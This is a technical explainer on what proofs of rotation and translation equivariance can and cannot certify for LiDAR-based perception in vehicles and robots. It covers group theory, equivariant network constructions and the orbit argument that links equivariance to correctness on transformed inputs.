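# What equivariance guarantees under rotation and translation can certify for safety-critical perception

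## What do equivariance and a certificate mean for a perception system?

A perception system uses raw measurements from cameras, radars or laser scanners to work out which objects surround a vehicle, aircraft or robot, where they are and which way they face. A neural network usually does the central part of this work, and engineers judge it mainly by running it on recorded data, which cannot contain every situation. For example, a car can stand at any angle to the sensor, and a detector that finds it at one angle may miss it or misjudge its size at another. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Transformation-Equivariant 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, observe that most detectors for 3D laser data do not explicitly model rotation and could give unreliable results on transformed input.

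Equivariance excludes this kind of inconsistency. A network is equivariant under rotation if rotating its input rotates its output in a known way, so that the detected boxes turn with the scene. Mathematical proofs show that some architectures have this property for every input and every rotation in a stated set, including inputs nobody has recorded. Few properties of neural networks hold that broadly, so safety engineers might want to use this one, though how far they can use it depends on what the proof covers.

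### From a laser scan to a box

Suppose a test vehicle has a LiDAR on its roof and a car is standing 20 metres ahead. The LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection gives one point with three coordinates, and a full sweep gives a point cloud, with some points on the car.

Software then prepares the cloud for the network. *Eyes All Around* (Darshan, Rajesh and Kumari, 2026) describes a pipeline for a 360-degree sensor in Indian city traffic. The pipeline cuts each scan into three 120-degree sectors, each overlapping its neighbours by 15 degrees on either side, so that a car on a boundary appears whole in at least one sector. It then groups the points into voxels, which are small cells of space, and a network computes features from the voxels. A final stage merges the detections from the three sectors and removes duplicates. The full perception pipeline consists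 of the physical scene, the sensor, the preprocessing, the network and the postprocessing, so a proof about the network covers only one part of it.

For the car, the pipeline reports a 3D bounding box with a class label such as "car". Wu and colleagues encode a box by its coordinates, size and orientation. On a road, this usually takes seven numbers: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading angle. Suppose the detector places the centre at (20, 0) metres in the ground plane, gives the car a length of 4.5 metres and a heading of 10 degrees, and labels it correctly.

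### Turning the scene by 30 degrees

If we now turn the entire point cloud 30 degrees anticlockwise about the sensor's vertical axis, we can work out how the right answer changes without looking at the data. The centre moves to about (17.3, 10.0) and the heading becomes 40 degrees, while the length remains 4.5 metres and the label remains "car". The formal definitions only make this relationship precise.

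A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) starts with the rotations of a square by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Combining any two of these gives another rotation in the set, the rotation by 0 degrees changes nothing, and each rotation can be reversed by one in the set. The formal definition also requires associativity, which means that when three rotations are combined in a fixed order, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. The rotations by every angle about the vertical axis also form a group, which is infinite.

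A group action is the rule by which the members of a group transform a particular kind of data. Under this rule, the identity must change nothing, and applying h and then g must have the same effect as applying the combined transformation gh. The same group can act differently on different kinds of data. The 30-degree turn acts on the point cloud by multiplying each point's coordinates by a rotation matrix. It acts on a box by rotating the centre, adding 30 degrees to the heading and keeping the dimensions. It leaves the class label unchanged. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) draw the same contrast between point clouds and class labels in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*.

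The orbit of an input x is the set of all versions g·x that the group can produce from it. Under the quarter turns, the orbit of the LiDAR scan has four members. Under all turns about the vertical axis, it is a closed loop of infinitely many scans.

With these terms, a network f is equivariant with respect to a group G if

f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every g in G and every input x.

A network f is equivariant to a rotation g if rotating the scan and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then rotating its output, or f(g·x) = g·f(x). Invariance is the special case f(g·x) = f(x), where the output does not change. Yu, Wu and Yi (2022), in *Rotationally Equivariant 3D Object Detection*, point out that a box detector needs both, because the shape of the box should be invariant and its orientation equivariant. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*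 (2025) rearranges the equivariance equation into a form that also serves as a practical test, in which rotating the input, running the network and rotating the output back should give f(x).

Marcos, Volpi and colleagues (2016), in *Rotation equivariant vector field networks*, use "equivariance" only for outputs that undergo the same transformation as the input, such as a map of car detections over an aerial photograph. They call the general case, such as the compass heading of each car, "covariance". Wu and colleagues follow the more common usage, in which "equivariance" covers both cases and the group can act on the output by a different rule than on the input.

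That rule depends on conventions that are easy to get wrong. Darshan and colleagues had to convert their labels to the coordinate frame of KITTI, a standard driving dataset. The conversion reverses the sign of the heading angle, so a turn that adds 30 degrees in one frame subtracts 30 degrees in the other. An engineer who tests an equivariant network with the wrong sign will wrongly conclude that it is not equivariant.

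The definition is also limited because the action above turns the whole scene. If the car ahead turns while the street stays where it is, the new scan is not in the orbit of the old one, and the equation places no constraint on the output. Yu and colleagues therefore aim for what they call object-level equivariance, in which each box follows its own object. They warn that context can disrupt this, because the features a network computes for a stationary chair may change when a desk next to it turns.

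### Which rotations a platform meets

*Geometric Algebra for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard names for the groups of transformations involved. SO(n) is the group of rotations in n dimensions, where n is 2 or 3 for perception. O(n) adds reflections to SO(n). SE(n) combines rotations and translations, so it contains every rigid motion that does not mirror the scene.

| Platform | Motion relative to the scene | Group |
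|---|---|---|
| Car with a roof-mounted LiDAR | Changes heading; drives over flat ground | SO(2) for heading alone, SE(2) with position |
| Drone with a 3D sensor | Yaws, pitches and rolls; moves in all directions | SO(3), or SE(3) with position |
| Spacecraft approaching another object | Any relative attitude | SO(3), or SE(3) with position |
| Aircraft with a camera along its roll axis | Rolls, which turns the image about its centre | SO(2) acting on the image |

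Wu and colleagues choose transformations of the ground plane because most transformations in driving occur there. This is a good approximation, but it has exceptions. A car on a ramp with a 10 percent gradient sits almost 6 degrees nose-up relative to a sensor still on the flat, and no turn about the vertical axis produces that view. Drones do not always need the larger group either. Schuchardt and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts trajectories from drone footage. The predicted path should rotate with the image, and a planar rotation is enough to describe this.

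Rotations in the plane commute, meaning that their order does not matter, but rotations in space generally do not. A margin note by Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein mistakenly lists rotations in space as commutative. If a drone makes a quarter turn about the vertical and then a quarter turn about its original forward direction, it ends up in a different orientation than if it makes the same two turns in reverse order. Software that combines yaw, pitch and roll in the wrong order therefore applies the wrong rotation g.

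### Exact, approximate and measured equivariance

A proof of equivariance covers only the transformations in its group, so the size of the group matters. Wu and colleagues' detector, TED, uses all translations in the ground plane but only a finite set of N rotations, each with and without a reflection, and N is 3 in their experiments. Three planar rotations can form a group only if they are rotations by 0, 120 and 240 degrees, which excludes the 30-degree turn in the running example. *RIDE* (2024) objects that both TED and Yu and colleagues' detector, EON, treat rotation through a few discrete angles, whereas its own method targets arbitrary angles.

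Exact equivariance to continuous groups is harder to achieve on a computer. Marcos and colleagues rotate the filters of an image network. Each filter is a small grid of numbers, so rotating it by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees requires interpolating between grid values, which makes the equivariance approximate. *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* (2026) reports that its convolutions have zero equivariance error in the continuous domain, but that discretisation introduces an error that depends partly on the grid spacing.

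Other networks are only approximately equivariant by design. Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, argue that real data satisfy a symmetry only roughly and that enforcing it strictly can make a model less expressive. They build layers whose deviation from equivariance can be adjusted, and they prove a bound on that deviation. Engineers can also train an ordinary network on rotated copies of its data, which often brings it close to equivariance, but Rahman and colleagues note that this method gives no guarantee after training.

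The equivariance error measures the departure. For one input and one transformation it is the distance

‖f(g·x) − g·f(x)‖,

which is zero for an exactly equivariant network. A single figure of this kind needs some care. If a network's outputs all double, the error doubles too, although its symmetry is no better or worse than before. Rahman and colleagues therefore divide by the size of the input and by the network's local sensitivity (the norm of its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives), and require the ratio to stay below a constant for every input and every member of the group. For boxes there is the further nuisance that positions are in metres and headings in degrees, so somebody has to decide how many degrees count as much as a metre.

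How one summarises the error over the group matters even more. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) uses a root-mean-square deviation over all transformations, while *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) uses the largest value over the group. A detector's heading might be off by 0.1 degrees at almost every rotation of the scene, but by 180 degrees within a single window one degree wide, where it reports the car back to front. Its mean error over the full circle would be about 0.6 degrees, its root-mean-square error about 9.5 degrees and its worst-case error 180 degrees. A safety argument needs to report the worst case, not just an average, because an error of 180 degrees makes an oncoming car look like a departing one.

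### Two meanings of "certify"

In neural network verification, a certificate is a proof that a model has a given property on a given set of inputs, or a bound that holds with a stated probability. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, express certification as a pair of conditions: for every input that satisfies the precondition, the network's output satisfies the postcondition. A typical certificate shows that every image within a small distance of a given photograph receives the photograph's correct label.

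A proof of equivariance qualifies as a certificate. It relates a network's output for x to its output for g·x, whereas the photograph example constrains one output at a time. The equation also doesn't include the correct answer for either input.

"Certification" has an older meaning in aviation, rail and the car industry. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a procedure in which a third party assures in writing that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. After reviewing 217 papers, Tambon and colleagues concluded that no certification method in that sense yet existed for machine-learning software. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a working group that included Airbus, Thales and Renault, uses the word broadly, whether or not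 an external authority is involved. "Approval" is therefore a safer name for an authority's decision that a product may be used. A theorem about a network is not an approval, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang assume that safety assurance also needs regulated processes and clear accountability.

Safety claims about a vehicle are also limited to a stated operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as road types, weather, speeds and sensor mounting. The ODD determines which transformations matter. If it includes steep ramps, a certificate for turns about the vertical axis covers only part of the ODD.

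### Four conditions between the proof and the road

Suppose that the detector has found the car correctly at one heading, and that an engineer wants to conclude that it will also do so after the scene has turned by g. Write w for the physical scene, s(w) for the data that reach the network, and y(w) for the true boxes. The conclusion follows from a chain of equalities:

f(s(g·w)) = f(g·s(w)) = g·f(s(w)) = g·y(w) = y(g·w).

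Each equals sign rests on an assumption about a different thing, and together they give four conditions.

1. The network is equivariant, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x). This has to hold for the software as it runs, and the steps around the network can disturb it. In the pipeline of Darshan and colleagues, a car at an azimuth of 90 degrees lies in one sector. After a 30-degree turn it lies in the overlap of two, and the merging step has two detections to reconcile.

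2. The task has the same symmetry, so that y(g·w) = g·y(w). Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, illustrate the failure with handwritten digits. A classifier that is invariant to half turns must give a 6 and a 9 the same label, and the proof of its invariance is no less valid for that.

3. The data transform as the mathematics assumes, so that s(g·w) = g·s(w). When the test vehicle turns on the spot, the LiDAR still measures the same side of the car ahead, and the points rotate almost rigidly. When the other car turns, the laser strikes different panels.

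4. Other evidence covers the remaining risks. The chain starts from a correct detection, f(s(w)) = y(w), and only testing or some other argument can supply that. A detector that reports no objects for any input is exactly equivariant, because an empty list turned by 30 degrees is still an empty list. Rain, dirt on the sensor and vehicle types missing from the training data also belong here, since no rotation or translation produces them.

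## How is equivariance built into a network, and what exactly is proved?

The equation f(g·x) = g·f(x) makes a claim about every input, so no finite set of tests can establish it. Designers instead restrict what each layer of the network can compute. If two layers f₁ and f₂ both satisfy the equation, then

f₂(f₁(g·x)) = f₂(g·f₁(x)) = g·f₂(f₁(x)),

so the two in sequence satisfy it too, and repeating this step extends the property to a network of any depth. A single layer that violates the equation breaks the argument for the whole network. The proofs make no use of the values of the learned weights. They hold before training, after training and after every later update.

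### Why convolution commutes with shifts

A convolutional layer slides a small filter ψ across an image x. At each position p it multiplies the filter by the pixels underneath and adds up the products:

(x ⋆ ψ)(p) = Σ_q x(q) ψ(q − p).

Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, prove in a few lines that this operation commutes with shifts. Shift the image by t, so that pixel q now holds the old value x(q − t). The output at p becomes

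Σ_q x(q − t) ψ(q − p) = Σ_q x(q) ψ(q − (p − t)) = (x ⋆ ψ)(p − t),

which is the old output shifted by t. The first equality only renames the summation variable, replacing q by q + t. This is legitimate because the sum runs over the entire grid, and a grid shifted by a whole number of pixels coincides with itself.

The proof assumes an infinite grid and whole-pixel shifts. Real images have edges, and Cohen and Welling claim equivariance only up to edge effects. *RING#* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same proof with an integral in place of the sum. This version allows shifts of any distance but assumes a signal defined at every point of a continuous line. The paper uses this result to locate a robot on a map by comparing features of the current scan with those of the map at every possible shift.

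The renaming trick does not work for rotations because the filter has an orientation. Cohen and Welling show that convolving a rotated image with a filter ψ gives the same result as convolving the original image with ψ rotated the opposite way, then rotating the output. Unless the rotation leaves ψ unchanged, this differs from convolving the original image with ψ itself and rotating the output.

### Group convolution over quarter turns

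The remedy is to apply every filter in all four orientations and keep all four results. For example, a filter might subtract the pixel on the left from the pixel on the right. If a pixel's neighbours have the values 7 (right), 4 (top), 1 (left) and 2 (bottom), turning the image 90 degrees anticlockwise about that pixel moves the 7 to the top, the 4 to the left, the 1 to the bottom and the 2 to the right.

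| Orientation of the filter | Original image | Image turned by 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (right minus left) | 7 − 1 = 6 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| 90° (top minus bottom) | 4 − 2 = 2 | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| 180° (left minus right) | 1 − 7 = −6 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| 270° (bottom minus top) | 2 − 4 = −2 | 1 − 7 = −6 |

The right-hand column contains the same four numbers as the middle one, each moved down one place, with the last moved to the top. This shift is the known rule g·f(x) that equivariance requires. An ordinary layer has only the first row, where the output changes from 6 to −2, and the 6 alone does not determine the −2.

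From the second layer onwards, the input already has one value per position and orientation, so the filters need an orientation coordinate as well. Cohen and Welling write both as functions on the group G and define

(x ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ_{h∈G} x(h) ψ(g⁻¹h).

The proof has the same form as the one for shifts. Transforming the input by u replaces x(h) with x(u⁻¹h), and renaming h as uh turns the sum into the old output at u⁻¹g. This step needs G to be a group, so that uh runs through every member once as h does. The proof would not apply to a network that used only rotations of 0, 90 and 180 degrees to save computation, because a quarter turn takes 180 to 270, which is not in the set.

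Cohen and Welling cover two groups in this way. The group p4 contains all whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns, and p4m adds mirror reflections. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) explains that, in practice, feature channels therefore come in fours for p4 and in eights for p4m. A final pooling layer merges each set of four. Taking the maximum gives 6 in both columns of the example, so the merged value is invariant at that pixel, but the map of merged values still turns with the image.

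The layers between the convolutions must also be equivariant. Setting negative values to zero (the ReLU function) meets this requirement, giving 6, 2, 0, 0 for the original and 0, 6, 2, 0 for the turned image. Adding a constant, or bias, is safe only if all four orientations share it. If the second row alone had a bias of 5, the original would give 6, 7, −6, −2 and the turned image −2, 11, 2, −6, which are not the same numbers reordered. Cohen and Welling set the same condition for batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features during training. If a programmer overlooks this condition, the network still trains normally but has no guarantee of equivariance.

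### Steerable kernels

Storing one channel per rotation takes more memory as the number of angles grows, and is impossible for a continuous range. Marcos and colleagues save memory by applying each filter at R angles and keeping only the strongest response and its angle, stored as a vector at every pixel. Their network for handwritten digits uses 17 angles, none of which is a multiple of 90 degrees except zero, so it is not exactly equivariant to any nonzero rotation.

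Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, treat the problem more generally. They assign to each feature a matrix ρ(g) that describes how its components change when the image turns by g. For brightness, ρ(g) is 1, because a pixel keeps its brightness when it moves. For an arrow, such as the direction in which brightness increases, ρ(g) is the rotation matrix itself. For the four-number lists in the example above, ρ(g) moves each number along one place, and *E(2)-Equivariant Graph Planning for Navigation* (2023) accordingly identifies group convolution on p4 as a case of steerable convolution. The kernel k, whose value at each position x is a matrix, must then satisfy

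k(gx) = ρ_out(g) k(x) ρ_in(g⁻¹) for every g in the group.

If the input and output are both scalars, like brightness, the constraint reduces to k(gx) = k(x). The kernel is constant on every circle around its centre, so it responds equally to edges in all directions. If the output is an arrow instead, the constraint becomes k(gx) = g k(x), and a kernel of arrows pointing away from the centre satisfies it. Convolving an image with that kernel gives a kind of local brightness gradient.

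To see why the constraint suffices, let a(y) be the input feature at position y. Rotating the input replaces it with ρ_in(g) a(g⁻¹y), and the layer's output at p becomes

∫ k(y − p) ρ_in(g) a(g⁻¹y) dy = ∫ k(g(z − g⁻¹p)) ρ_in(g) a(z) dz = ρ_out(g) ∫ k(z − g⁻¹p) a(z) dz.

The first step substitutes y = gz. The second applies the constraint, and ρ_in(g⁻¹) and ρ_in(g) then cancel. The result is the original output, moved to its new position and multiplied by ρ_out(g), as equivariance requires.

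Weiler and Cesa solve the constraint for O(2) and its subgroups, which include SO(2) and the finite sets of N evenly spaced rotations with or without reflections. In each case the network is also equivariant to translations. The constraint fixes how a kernel varies with angle but not with distance. Because the constraint is linear, software can compute a complete set of basic solutions in advance and let training adjust only their coefficients. Training therefore cannot produce a kernel that violates the constraint.

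Arrows need different nonlinearities from plain numbers. Applying ReLU to each component of (3, −4) gives (3, 0), which a quarter turn takes to (0, 3). If we turn first, we get (4, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the order matters. Weiler and Cesa list functions that avoid this problem, such as one that shortens an arrow without changing its direction. Their software library also attaches the transformation rule to every feature and rejects an operation if the feature's rule isn't the one the operation expects. This catches some of the programming errors that would invalidate the proof.

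The guarantee for the finished network has two limits. Weiler and Cesa say in a footnote that on a pixel grid, equivariance is exact only for quarter turns and reflections. Their method also lets designers switch to a smaller group in deeper layers, for instance because small edges in a photograph point in all directions while whole objects usually stand upright. The proof for the whole network then covers only the smaller group, even if the early layers are equivariant under the larger one.

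### Networks that work directly on points

LiDAR points have real-valued coordinates, so a rotation can act on them exactly (up to rounding) as long as the network does not place them on a grid. Vector Neurons (Deng, Litany and colleagues, 2021) replaces each number in a hidden layer with a three-dimensional vector. Stack C such vectors as the rows of a matrix V. A linear layer multiplies V from the left by a weight matrix W, and a rotation R multiplies V from the right, so the layer is equivariant because matrix multiplication is associative: W(VR) = (WV)R.

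For each vector q, the nonlinearity computes a second vector k from the same features. If the angle between q and k is at most 90 degrees, the layer leaves q unchanged. Otherwise, it removes the part of q that lies along k. Rotating the input turns q and k together, so the angle between them stays the same, the same rule applies, and the output turns with the input. A fixed bias vector would break equivariance because it would not turn with the input. The proof covers all rotations in SO(3), and also translations if the software first subtracts the centroid from all points.

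EGNN, a graph network that Satorras, Hoogeboom and Welling published in 2021, uses relative positions. Each point i has a position x_i and a list of ordinary numbers h_i. In every layer, each pair of points produces a message

m_ij = φ(h_i, h_j, ‖x_i − x_j‖²),

where φ is a small neural network. The layer then moves each point by a weighted sum of the differences x_i − x_j, with weights that depend only on the messages, and updates h_i from the messages as well. If we replace every x_i by Rx_i + t, the distances and hence the messages stay the same, the differences turn by R, and the new positions become R times the old new positions plus t. This short calculation proves equivariance to all rotations, translations and reflections. Reflections come with the design whether or not anybody wants them, so the h_i are identical for a left-hand-drive car and for its right-hand-drive mirror image.

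The proof for EGNN also assumes that the initial features h_i do not change when the scene moves. The strength of a laser return might reasonably meet this assumption. Height above the road stays the same when the scene turns about the vertical axis but changes when it tilts, so an engineer who adds height to h_i narrows the proof from all rotations in SO(3) to rotations about the vertical axis, perhaps without noticing.

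### Canonicalisation and its jumps

All the designs so far constrain the inside of the network. Canonicalisation leaves an ordinary network f as it is and standardises its input. A rule h assigns each input x a pose h(x), and the system computes

F(x) = h(x)·f(h(x)⁻¹·x).

Canonicalisation uses a rule h to estimate the pose of the input x, moves x into a standard pose, runs the network f, and then moves the output back, so the full model is F(x) = h(x)·f(h(x)⁻¹·x). If h(g·x) = g·h(x) for every transformation g, then h(g·x)⁻¹·(g·x) = h(x)⁻¹·x. The network therefore receives the same standardised input for every transformed copy of x, and F is exactly equivariant for any f.

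This works well for translations, where one can subtract the position of the first point. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) uses this example. For rotations in the plane, a natural rule is to turn the cloud until its first point lies on the positive x-axis. Suppose the first point is at (0.01, 0) metres and sensor noise moves it 2 centimetres, to (−0.01, 0). The standard pose then changes by 180 degrees, and the output jumps unless f happens to treat both orientations alike. The equivariance proof remains valid, because moving one point is not a rotation of the cloud.

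A cleverer rule cannot remove the problem, because Dym and colleagues prove that no continuous canonicalisation exists for SO(d) acting on n numbered points when n ≥ d ≥ 2. Two points in the plane show why. Suppose the first point stays on the positive x-axis while the second moves in a full circle around the origin, and we track the rotation that takes the standard pose to the input. If the circle has radius zero, nothing moves, so the rotation makes no turns. Now suppose the circle grows while the first point moves to the origin. When the first point reaches the origin, the inputs around the circle are all rotated copies of one another, so they share one standard pose and the rotation makes one full turn. Under a continuous rule, the number of turns would have to change continuously from 0 to 1, which is impossible because it is always a whole number.

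The theorem applies to learned rules as well as hand-written ones. In experiments, Dym and colleagues also found jumps in a trained canonicalisation pipeline for point clouds. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) cites the theorem to explain why some canonicalisation methods perform poorly. The points of a LiDAR scan have no natural order, and Dym and colleagues leave open whether unordered clouds admit a continuous canonicalisation.

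### Averaging over poses

Averaging over all members of a finite group avoids the choice of a single pose:

F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_{g∈G} g·f(g⁻¹·x).

For a continuous group, an integral replaces the sum. This F is equivariant for any f and continuous whenever f is. Since f can be any function, it can include the step that sorts points into voxels, and the proof for a finite set of rotations still holds. The outputs must be things one can average, such as score maps. Lists of boxes need a merging rule that is itself equivariant. The main drawback is that running time grows with the number of poses. Wu and colleagues report that applying four transformations to the detector PointRCNN increases its time per detection from about 0.1 to more than 0.4 seconds.

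Frame averaging reduces the cost by averaging only over a subset F(x) of the group that depends on the input and moves with it, so that F(g·x) = gF(x):

(1/|F(x)|) Σ_{g∈F(x)} g·f(g⁻¹·x).

For example, one can align a point cloud with its longest axis and include both directions along that axis, because nothing distinguishes the two ends. The jumps then return, because a tiny change in a cloud that is almost as wide as it is long can turn the longest axis by 90 degrees. Dym and colleagues prove that for rotations in the plane and two or more points, no frame of finite size preserves continuity.

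They solve this by giving the poses unequal weights. In the plane, each point contributes the rotation that would bring it onto the positive x-axis, and the weight of that rotation falls smoothly to zero before the point is close enough to the origin to make the rotation unstable. The resulting averages are continuous. However, a cloud of n points can require n runs of the network in the plane and n(n − 1) in space. For 20,000 points in space, that is about 400 million runs. Sampling a few poses at random takes less computation, but the equation then holds only on average over the random draws. Dym and colleagues tested sampling on a related toy problem, recognising digits from 100 points regardless of the points' order. With one sample, one of their weighted frames reached 75.5 percent accuracy, compared with 85.6 percent for a discontinuous sorting rule. With 25 samples, it reached 88.4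 percent.

### What the design of TED proves

Wu and colleagues wanted a detector that runs in real time, and their TED combines shared weights with pooling over a few poses:

1. It makes six copies of the LiDAR scan, using three rotations, each with and without a reflection.
2. It sorts each copy into voxels and processes all six with the same sparse convolution, which skips empty space.
3. It flattens the six sets of features into maps seen from above, aligns them with the first copy by interpolation and keeps the largest value at each place. A further network proposes boxes from the combined map.
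4. For each proposed box, it collects the matching features from all six copies and merges them into one list of numbers, from which it refines the box.

If the scan turns by 120 degrees, TED's six copies are the same six point clouds in a different order, because the six transformations form a group. Each copy goes through the same weights, so the features after step 2 are also the same apart from their order. Up to this point, the equivariance is exact for the six transformations, apart from rounding.

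Step 3 weakens the result. A square grid rotated by 120 degrees does not line up with the original grid, so the map interpolated from the rotated scan only approximates a rotated copy of the original map. The proposal network then processes this map in a single orientation with ordinary convolution, which is not guaranteed to be equivariant under rotation.

After a turn of 30 degrees, none of the six new copies coincides with an earlier one, so the argument does not apply. For the angles in between, TED relies on its features varying smoothly and on what it has learned. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that TED is "not strictly transformation-equivariant" and that more rotations and smaller voxels would bring it closer. They stopped at three rotations because of speed. The LiDAR-only version processes 20.1 scans per second with one rotation, 11.1 with three and 9.3 with four.

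Zhu, Han and colleagues make the same compromise in *4D Panoptic Segmentation as Invariant and Equivariant Field Prediction* (2023). Their network labels every LiDAR point with a class and an object identity over time. They replace SO(2) with n evenly spaced rotations and expect training on rotated data to cover the angles in between. Each filter consists of a small set of points in space, which needs the same symmetry as the chosen rotations. The standard set of 15 points works for two, three or six rotations, but four rotations require a set of 19.

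### What training on rotated copies establishes

Data augmentation tries to fill the gaps by training. It gives no guarantee for a single network, because training only reduces the average error over a finite sample of scans and angles. Even if that error reached zero, the equation would be guaranteed only for the sampled pairs, and the network could still behave differently one degree away or on a scan from another street. Cohen and Welling point out that an ordinary network becomes equivariant if it learns rotated copies of the same filter. An engineer could check the trained weights for such copies, but nothing in training forces them to match exactly.

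*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves a stronger result for deep ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. If every member trains on all transformed copies of the data, the average is equivariant at every stage of training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. The individual members are generally not equivariant. A symmetry argument makes the ensemble result plausible. If a filter and its rotated copy are equally likely at the start, and no orientation is more common in the data, then every trained network has an equally likely counterpart with the rotated behaviour, and their deviations cancel in the average.

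The theorem applies to an average over infinitely many, infinitely wide networks. In a finite ensemble, the members' deviations from equivariance don't cancel completely. If those deviations are independent, the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of members, so ten members reduce it to about a third of a single network's error and a hundred to about a tenth. These are typical sizes, and the error on a particular scan can be larger. As with averaging over poses, a detector that outputs boxes also needs a rule for merging them, which the theorem does not cover.

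### The constructions compared

"Exact" in the table refers to the mathematical definition of each construction. Striding, padding, interpolation and rounding can each introduce errors when the network runs as software.

| Construction | Group in the proof | Exact or approximate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Whole-pixel shifts | Exact | Infinite grid, same filter everywhere |
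| Group convolution (p4, p4m) | Whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns; p4m adds reflections | Exact | All orientations share weights and biases |
| Steerable convolution | Translations with SO(2), O(2) or a finite subgroup | Exact in the continuous plane; on pixels, only for quarter turns and reflections | Kernels satisfy the constraint, nonlinearities match the feature type |
| Vector Neurons | SO(3) | Exact | No fixed bias vectors; centred cloud if translations matter |
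| EGNN | Rotations, translations and reflections | Exact | Initial point features do not change when the scene moves |
| Canonicalisation | Any group with a well-defined pose rule | Exact, but often discontinuous | The pose rule is itself equivariant |
| Averaging over a finite group | The chosen finite group | Exact | The network runs on every pose, and the outputs can be averaged |
| TED | Three rotations with reflections, plus ground-plane shifts | Approximate | Interpolation and the proposal network preserve the symmetry closely enough |
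| Augmentation, single network | None | No proof | Training carries over to new scans and angles |
| Augmentation, deep ensemble | The group used for augmentation | Exact only in the limit | Infinitely many, infinitely wide members |

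## What does exact equivariance establish about inputs that were never tested?

A proof of equivariance establishes how a network's output for an input relates to its outputs for transformed copies of that input, but all of these outputs may be wrong. To conclude anything about correctness, we need two more premises: the correct output transforms in the same way as the network's output, and the error score stays the same when both are transformed. If both premises hold, testing one input gives the result for every transformed copy of it.

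### The orbit argument

Write y(x) for the true boxes in scan x, and ℓ(a, b) for a score that measures how far a prediction a is from the truth b. The argument assumes that

1. the network is equivariant, so f(g·x) = g·f(x);
2. the task is equivariant, so y(g·x) = g·y(x);
3. the score does not change when prediction and truth move together, so ℓ(g·a, g·b) = ℓ(a, b).

For every g in the group, it follows that

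ℓ(f(g·x), y(g·x)) = ℓ(g·f(x), g·y(x)) = ℓ(f(x), y(x)).

The first equality follows from the equivariance of the network and the task, and the second follows from the property of the score. The score is therefore the same on the whole orbit of x. If the network is correct on x, it is also correct on every rotated copy of x, including copies that nobody has recorded.

Suppose the true centre of the car is at (20, 0) metres and the detector outputs (20.3, 0.4), an error of 0.5 metres. After the scene rotates by 30 degrees, the true centre is at about (17.32, 10.00) and an equivariant detector outputs about (17.38, 10.50), so the error is still 0.5 metres.

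Not every perception task is equivariant, and the condition on the score can also fail. Beck and Ochs (2025), in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*, point out that the condition holds for any score based on a distance that the group preserves, and for every score when the labels do not change, as in classification. But a safety requirement may limit the sideways error, say to 0.45 metres, because a sideways error can put a car in the wrong lane. In the example, turning the scene increases the sideways error from 0.4 to 0.5 metres, although the total error stays the same. The detector therefore passes at one heading and fails at the other, which is consistent with the theorems because the sideways error does not meet the condition.

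If the network is only approximately equivariant, its error can vary over the orbit. When rotations preserve the distance used to measure error, the triangle inequality shows that the error on g·x differs from the error on x by at most the equivariance error ‖f(g·x) − g·f(x)‖. Suppose this is at most 0.05 metres for every input and rotation. An engineer who needs errors below 0.5 metres at every heading can then test at one heading with a limit of 0.45 metres. An average equivariance error of 0.05 metres would not justify this, because the deviation might be larger for the tested scene.

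### Which transformations need checking, and whether the converse holds

*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) extends the argument to networks that predict how a scene will change over several steps. It also shows that a network exactly equivariant to each of a few basic transformations is equivariant to every combination of them, so the combinations don't have to be checked separately. In one experiment, six basic transformations, each either applied or not, cover 64 combinations.

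If a detector is equivariant to a 1-degree turn, it is also equivariant to all 360 whole-degree turns, but not necessarily to the angles in between. Equivariance errors can add up over repeated turns, so if the error for a 1-degree turn is at most 1 centimetre on every input, the error for a 30-degree turn can be as large as 30 centimetres.

Wang also proves a converse: a network whose error is constant over orbits for every equivariant task must itself be equivariant. A short version of the proof starts with a network that violates the equation for some x and g. Now choose a task whose true answer for x happens to be f(x). Because the task is equivariant, its true answer for g·x is g·f(x). The network makes no error on x, but on g·x its error is ‖f(g·x) − g·f(x)‖, which is greater than zero. (The proof assumes that no transformation except the identity leaves x unchanged, since otherwise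 the task might need two different answers for the same input.)

Measuring equal errors at all headings does not show that a network is equivariant, which is why the words "every equivariant task" matter. For example, a detector that places every box half a metre too far along the sensor's x-axis has the same error at every heading, but it isn't equivariant because the offset does not rotate with the scene.

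### Failures spread in the same way

The orbit argument holds even when the score is bad. An exactly equivariant detector that misses a car at one heading misses it at every heading. In the extreme case, a detector that never reports an object is exactly equivariant and misses every car.

Trained networks can also be equivariant but inaccurate. Beck and Ochs trained a rotation-equivariant network to classify 3D shapes from the ModelNet dataset. Its error rate was 86.8 percent, only 2 percent lower in relative terms than an ordinary network's.

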